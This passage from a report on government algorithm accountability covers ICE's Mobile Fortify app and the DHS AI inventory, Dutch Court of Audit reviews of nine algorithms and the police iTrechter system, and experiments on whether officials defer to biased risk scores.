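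Since 2018 the department has also used a tool called Chinook, which condenses long applications into short summaries for officers. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent. The department replies that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. Ms Okafor cannot tell from a standard refusal letter whether the triage system, a Chinook summary or the officer's own reading counted against her, so she may not know which software to ask about.

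Das and colleagues also found that the assessment gives too little weight to delays. If Ms Okafor's visa arrives the week after the wedding, she has missed the event even though the department granted her application. A description of one uniform procedure also leaves out how applicants' circumstances differ by country. Officers consider nationality and travel history, and challenging a decision is harder from abroad.

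People who post about visas on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and those with quick approvals have less reason to write. Their posts are good evidence of what applicants did not understand, but they cannot show whether the triage system treated anyone unfairly. Applicants who blamed an algorithm may have been wrong about its role.

### Mobile Fortify and the unfinished assessment

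Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to identify people during operations. An officer photographs a person's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, which return possible matches with biographical details. The *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats says that officers use the app to determine citizenship or immigration status, and that ICE deployed it while it was still in beta.

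The public first heard of the app from leaked emails, through 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | DHS completes a short privacy analysis of the app |
| 20 May 2025 | Official start of use |
| June 2025 | 404 Media reports on the app |
| July 2025 | DHS has an updated inventory, which does not list the app |
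| January 2026 | DHS lists the app, with its impact assessment "in-progress" |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for agencies to meet the high-impact rules or stop |
| July 2026 | DHS posts an update, dated 12 June, that fills in most of the missing safeguards |

By early 2026, officers had been using the app for eight months, but ICE had not finished the required assessment. In a searchable copy of the department's *AI Use Case Inventory* from that time, ICE lists testing, the impact assessment, independent review and the appeal process as "in-progress". It planned to identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment and had not yet done so.

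Agencies had until April 2026 to comply with the AI rules, so ICE did not necessarily break them by starting early. DHS's own privacy policy is a greater difficulty, because it expects a full privacy impact assessment for mobile apps that collect sensitive data such as face images and locations. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, DHS relied instead on a privacy threshold analysis, a shorter document normally used to decide whether a full assessment is needed. That analysis acknowledged that officers would collect faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

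The January inventory gave the first official confirmation that the technology behind Mobile Fortify came from the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported. It also partly answered a question members of Congress had asked ICE about testing. According to MeriTalk, ICE wrote in its entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app. ICE's entry refers readers to CBP's for details of the models, so responsibility for the app is split between two entries and two agencies.

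ICE's entry lists "None" under "Demographic Variables", but this describes only the app's inputs. It does not rule out racial differences in false matches like those the National Physical Laboratory found in the British police algorithm. A larger database also makes false matches more likely. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases with over 1.2 billion face images. That is about sixty times the number of custody photographs in the British database, though a single search may not cover all 1.2 billion.

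By July, ICE had changed its answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights. EconoTimes quotes the new answer: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no monitoring results or error rate. The public also could not tell from the inventory whether the app had met the conditions for continued use on 3 April, because the update came more than three months later.

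In February 2026 the GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information. This is consistent with everything above, because a field marked "in-progress" counts as answered. The auditors checked whether the information was present and did not establish whether any listed system worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards, and that the public cannot judge the risks of particular systems from the entries.

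Facial recognition is also spreading beyond the agencies that compile the inventory. In November 2025 CBP provided a facial recognition app for state and local police, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, describes a DHS document with plans to give local police the technology that federal immigration agents use. The inventory law applies to federal agencies, so a local force would not have to publish an entry.

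### Agencies that classify their own systems

Mobile Fortify was at least listed as a high-impact use. American agencies classify their own systems. The rules presume that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency's officials can determine that a particular system is not, which exempts it from the additional safeguards.

In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". High-impact uses were therefore 25 per cent of the total, but would have been 47 per cent if DHS had accepted the presumption every time. Many of the 46 belonged to CBP and ICE, which together accounted for over half of the department's AI uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

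The DHS inventory includes ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants so that officers can find people. DHS argues that the output is just an address and that officers check it before deciding what to do. That description is fair, but a wrong address can still bring armed officers to the wrong home. Just Security had criticised similar reasoning in an earlier inventory, where DHS decided that a CBP system for detecting people at the border did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output, although the system exists to start the process of finding and stopping them. Just Security pointed out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, and that DHS had read the phrase more narrowly.

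New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in 2024, before the present rules took effect, DHS first classed 33 per cent of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced the share to 20 per cent after downgrading several immigration tools.

A downgrade can also remove information that the public already had. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the July update with the January version. CBP had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about risk management. ICE had moved a licence plate reader, which had been operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that exempts limited trials from the minimum safeguards. It had also deleted its answers about the tool's safeguards, though these had all said "in-progress".

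Some changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. ICE disclosed that officers had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, a year before the tool's use was recorded in the inventory. ICE also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop reports no official reason for the retirement, so it is unclear whether the April deadline played a part. An expert quoted by FedScoop guessed that the score had not been useful.

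### Box-ticking, and who benefits from it

Critics have long suspected that registers give the appearance of accountability without the substance. Cath and Jansen, cited by Peljto and colleagues, called this "ethics theater" in 2022. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Amsterdam later registered its welfare model, Smart Check, but the entry leaves out the results that ended the pilot.

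Officials who complete the forms seem to get more out of them than the public does. Nieuwenhuizen called the Dutch register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". To fill in an entry, civil servants had to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. Another study, of six Dutch public organisations, reported similar findings. This evidence comes largely from people inside the organisations, and nobody has shown that registration made a system less biased. But a form could plausibly have helped at DUO, where a question about effects on students of different origins might have led staff to go to Statistics Netherlands years earlier.

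Oversight bodies and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the published information was of limited use. In 2024 the Rotterdam Court of Audit found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. Citizens find many entries too technical, while experts find that they lack detail. Nieuwenhuizen recommends writing for regulators, journalists and campaign groups, who can act on what they learn.

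De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested what eight participants from a Dutch city's staff, municipal ombudsmen and civil society organisations could do with an entry in the city's register. The register lists 20 systems, and the researchers chose Avola, a program that applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the decision. Its entry is fairly full. It describes the data, the caseworker's role, the complaints procedure and the relevant laws, and records that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

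The participants drew maps of everyone who influences the system and the information each receives. The researchers then used a method from aviation and industrial safety to find places where someone has to control a process but lacks the power or feedback to do so. For instance, a caseworker can correct a wrong recommendation only if something in the file shows that it is wrong. The exercise identified hazards that were not apparent from the register alone, including wrongly denied benefits, gradual decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest mistakes. The register entry gave the group a starting point, but most of the useful knowledge came from the participants. Because there were only eight of them, none of whom were benefit recipients, the exercise could establish what might go wrong but not how often it does.

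Journalists and auditors have used American inventories in much the same way. The GAO asked officials about the two cybersecurity uses in an earlier DHS inventory and learned that one was not AI. DHS admitted that it did not check whether the uses it listed were AI. *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025) describes how two campaign groups, Just Futures Law and Mijente, spent months studying the department's AI tools and its inventory. Reporters could document the deleted answers about the travellers' app only because DHS had published those answers in January. Das and colleagues found from Canada's register that a border agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other registered system.

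These examples support keeping the lists, even bad ones. They also suggest that a register works best as an index for people who already have the time and skill to investigate. Registers are least reliable for systems an agency would rather not discuss, because officials have the most reason to omit those, describe them vaguely or classify them as low-risk. Mobile Fortify's inventory entry came seven months after the leak. A European border agency could keep a similar app out of public view altogether, because the app would belong in the closed section of the EU database.

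After surveying 34 registers in the EU, the researcher Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana proposed that registration should be compulsory and cover both systems in development and retired ones. They also proposed requiring public bodies to explain any field they leave empty. Under that rule, CBP could still have downgraded its travellers' app but would have had to say why it erased the answers.

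## Audits and human review

Agencies write their own register entries, but auditors can ask for the evidence behind them, and some auditors have a legal right to see it. One of these is the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), an independent office that examines how the national government spends money and carries out policy. In May 2022 it reported that six of the nine government algorithms it had examined failed its basic requirements.

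### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Dutch government had no common set of requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote one in 2021, based on existing laws and standards. The court's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) groups the audit questions under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management. For example, the auditors ask whether the agency has written down what the algorithm is for, whether the training data are representative, and who can change the code.

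Each agency had to explain how it limited each risk and supply documents to prove it. The auditors rated every safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then judged how much risk remained. A system failed if the remaining risk was high on even one of the most important points.

| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed | – |
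| Finds addresses for traffic fines | Passed | – |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | – |
| Scores businesses' applications for Covid support | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses housing benefit applications | Failed | IT management |
| Assesses state pension applications | Failed | IT management |
| Predicts where and when crime will occur | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |
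| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Poor agreements with the supplier |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed | Agency cannot see how it works |

Three of the six algorithms that failed did so mainly because the agencies could not show that only the right staff had access to the system, so the result does not mean that six of the nine were biased. The failure rate is also weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general, because the court deliberately chose systems where it expected problems. It excluded systems no longer in use, such as the childcare benefits model.

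The court found that most of the agencies had never checked for bias. It concluded that it could not rule out bias in some of the systems, but it did not calculate error rates by group itself. It also found that six of the nine agencies used neither nationality nor anything derived from it as an input. DUO's points table for student grants had no such input either, so this finding does not establish that those six agencies' systems were unbiased.

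Dutch law lets the court inspect the records of ministries and many of the bodies that work for them. The agencies showed the court their models, and the auditors could broadly explain how these worked, except for the passport photograph system, which an outside supplier had built and maintained. The contract had no clear terms on the algorithm, so the agency did not know which features of a photograph the algorithm used. If the algorithm rejected some groups' photographs more often, neither the agency nor the auditors could have found out from the agency's files. *Can AI be Auditable? (2025)* cites an older argument by the accounting scholar Michael Power that auditing is partly "an active process of making things auditable", and nobody had done this for the photograph system.

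The Netherlands Court of Audit can report its findings to parliament but cannot switch a system off. After the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the departments' own technology and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the audit during repairs, and they said it was. Several agencies disputed the findings, and the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

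### The police, four years later

The court has audited algorithms every year since, usually three at a time, according to a letter to parliament from the state secretary for the interior (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of the court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, reports that audited organisations have greatly improved their privacy records. The two were describing the effects of their own work, but the court's later audits offer some check on their account.

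In 2026 the court examined iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number plate cameras for patterns of suspicious behaviour. When a vehicle on the motorway fits a profile, the system produces a "hit", and officers decide whether to follow it up. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year. The police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks covered in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*.

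But the police had not done the privacy impact assessment that the law required. In its answers to MPs, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit) added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly justified the personal data they used. They tighten a profile if they notice that it wrongly catches a particular group, but they are unlikely to notice unless somebody counts how often this happens.

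The crime prediction system had failed in 2022 partly because the same police force had done no privacy assessment or bias check. Four years later, another of the force's algorithms had much the same gaps. Auditing one system evidently does not ensure that an agency will do better with the next.

### Audit offices compare notes

The Dutch court had also worked with the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom on a shared guide, dated November 2020 in AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* summarises the guide for other public auditors. Beckstrom writes that much of the work resembles an ordinary project audit and doesn't always need a machine-learning specialist. An auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model when the consultants leave. A specialist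 may try to reproduce the model from its documentation and check that the developers did not test it on its training data, since that would make it look better than it is.

The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* also warns that developers often concentrate on a numerical performance score and neglect fairness and legal requirements. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* describes a newer catalogue, which adds Brazil to the group and covers each stage from planning to monitoring a system in use.

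Few governments seem ready for such questions. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by 12 members of the European association of state audit offices, compared national preparations for AI between May 2024 and December 2025. Every country reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. All lacked AI experts and relied on outside suppliers for at least some of their cloud computing. Governments monitored their AI projects inconsistently and tended to measure efficiency rather than risk or quality of service. These findings about readiness rely partly on governments' own answers and do not show how well any particular algorithm works.

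### What each kind of access can reveal

If an auditor examines the housing allowance model in Mrs Demir's city, the faults she can find depend on what the city lets her see. The table covers four possible faults: a threshold that harms one group more than another, a proxy for ethnicity, a label that does not mean what people think it does, and misuse by staff.

| Access | Unfair threshold | Proxy | Bad label | Misuse by staff |
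|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Only with test cases from known groups | Possibly, by changing one detail at a time | No | No |
| Documents | Who set it, and why | Inputs to suspect | Often | Only what staff are supposed to do |
| Code and model | Its exact value | How much each input matters | Sometimes its name | No |
| Training data | Likely effect of other thresholds | Yes, if the data show or allow an estimate of ethnicity | Yes, by rereading old files | No |
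| Outcomes by group, with staff logs | Yes | The effect, but not which input causes it | Not if the outcomes use the same label | Yes |

An auditor who can see only the system's outputs can submit an invented claim with one employer, then the same claim with two. If the system flags only the second, she knows that the number of employers affects the result. She still doesn't know that most people with two employers in this city were born abroad, or that the model predicts overpayments rather than fraud. With access to the documents, she could find out what the model predicts in five minutes.

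An auditor needs the old case files to find out how reliably the label "overpayment found" identifies fraud. She might reread 200 files with that label and discover that 160 were honest mistakes. Rereading them would not show whether a caseworker stopped payments without the required investigation, so she also needs the dates of each flag, investigation and stopped payment.

For these four faults, auditors would probably learn more from the documents and the outcomes by group than from the source code alone, although agencies and campaigners often fight hardest over the code, as in the Spanish electricity discount case. Outcomes broken down by origin exposed the bias in DUO's manual selection, which was not in any code. The code matters more when the fault is a wrongly programmed rule, as it may have been in Spain.

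### Who does the audit

An agency's own analysts usually have the best access to its systems, but they are also the least independent reviewers. They can see every file, and if their managers agree, they can change the system the same week. But the managers may not agree, as in Rotterdam, or may withhold the results, as the British benefits department did at first.

When an agency hires an outside auditor, the contract determines what the auditor can see and what it investigates. Algorithm Audit got detailed figures for DUO, but its remit did not include how the bias in the manual selection arose. The client may also decide when the public learns the results, as the Home Office did with the test of police face searches. An auditor that hopes for more work from the client also has a reason to soften its criticism.

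A state audit office chooses its own subjects and publishes its findings, but it depends on ministers and parliament to act on them, and at three algorithms a year it will never reach most systems. Regulators can impose fines themselves, as the Dutch privacy regulator did over the tax authority's use of nationality data. Journalists are independent too, but they generally have to rely on freedom-of-information laws, and it took Lighthouse Reports nearly two years to get what it needed from Rotterdam.

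No type of audit is best on all three counts. The most promising arrangement is probably for agencies to test their systems continuously and keep the records, while an independent auditor with legal access checks some of those tests without warning.

### Testing, contracts and publication

The passport photograph system shows why agencies have to start testing before they buy. The agency could have asked each supplier to process 1,000 acceptable photographs from each of several groups. If a system rejected 5 per cent of one group's photographs and 8 per cent of another's, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 photographs per group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so a quick demonstration by the supplier would not be enough.

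The Algemene Rekenkamer recommends written agreements with suppliers and continuous monitoring of compliance. In practice, the contract would need to give the agency the right to rerun its tests on every new version, to keep logs, and to give outside auditors the same access. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, because afterwards the supplier can charge for access or refuse it.

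Agencies need to test for bias more than once, because both the model and the people it scores change. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model passed its first tests but failed in the live trial. The Dutch court wants agencies to check for bias continuously, during design and use. But van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen point out that there is no standard way to deal with bias. An agency should at least write down in advance which groups it will compare, which measure it will use and how large a gap would make it stop. Otherwise it can pick a measure that makes the model look fair after seeing the results.

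Publishing the result lets outsiders object if the agency ignores it. Some researchers also want the EU's AI Act to require outside audits of high-risk systems and to guarantee auditors access to data and models. At a minimum, an agency could publish its error rates and the date of its last test.

### When an official checks the result

Agencies that use risk scores often reassure the public that an official makes the final decision. The British benefits department, the Home Office and the US Department of Homeland Security have all made versions of this argument. This argument holds only if the official can recognise a wrong result and has the time and authority to reject it.

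Even a fairly good check may leave a bias in place. In the invented example from the first section, a system wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the honest claimants in group A and 18.8 per cent of those in group B. If k is the share of wrong flags that officials catch, then:

false positive rate after review = false positive rate before review × (1 − k)

If officials catch half the wrong flags in both groups, the rates fall to 2.8 and 9.4 per cent. This halves the number of honest people harmed, but those in group B are still more than three times as likely to be harmed. To close the gap, officials would have to catch about 85 per cent of the wrong flags in group B while catching half of those in group A. They would also miss wrongful claims that the system never flagged, because they don't review them.

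Officials might catch more mistakes if they could see how a model works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in "Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" (2021), using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model that used either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only its predicted price.

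People who saw a two-feature model and its weights were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it more closely when it was right, and people who saw the weights were worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. In one test case, the model priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to how unusual the flat was.

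The participants were not estate agents, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. A trained caseworker might do better, although one with a heavy caseload and a close deadline might not. The result is still a problem for cities like Amsterdam, which chose a readable model partly so that staff could understand it. A readable model helps a developer or an auditor who has time to study it, but an agency should test whether it also helps an official with a single case before relying on it for that purpose.

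### Do officials defer to algorithms?

In "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants decided on teachers' contracts at an imaginary school and were given a prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, other information cast doubt on the prediction, and participants were no more likely to follow it when they were told it came from an algorithm.

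The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were also more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Neither pattern appeared in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal.

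The experiments found no automation bias, but they do not rule it out. They compared algorithms with human experts, so people could have trusted both too much. They also involved only one imaginary decision, whereas a caseworker may see hundreds of scores and get used to agreeing with them.

"The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination" (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul's team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, some said that they put their company's interests before fairness.

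That same year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues published "No Thoughts Just AI", in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to overrule the advice, whereas officials often have more information for judging such advice.

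Real caseworkers have sometimes done much better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score and decide whether to open an investigation. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 per cent.

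These were real cases over several years, so they are better evidence about caseworkers than an online experiment, although a smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were right. The staff had heard the caller's account, so they knew things the algorithm did not. DUO's staff, whose choices made the bias worse, had much less information.

An agency therefore has to measure what its own reviewers do to know whether they reduce bias. The Dutch police could not say how many iTrechter hits officers followed up overall, or how many of those produced a result, although the motorway team did track its own profiles. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the officers' judgement corrects the algorithm or adds more bias.

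Ben Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), argues that agencies should have to show that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. Mrs Demir's city could test its oversight by taking 100 closed claims that a careful investigation had found to be correct, half of them from people born abroad, marking them all "high risk" and mixing them into a training exercise for its officials. If the officials cleared 45 of the 50 claims from people born in the country but only 30 of the 50 from people born abroad, the city would know that its human check was contributing to the bias.
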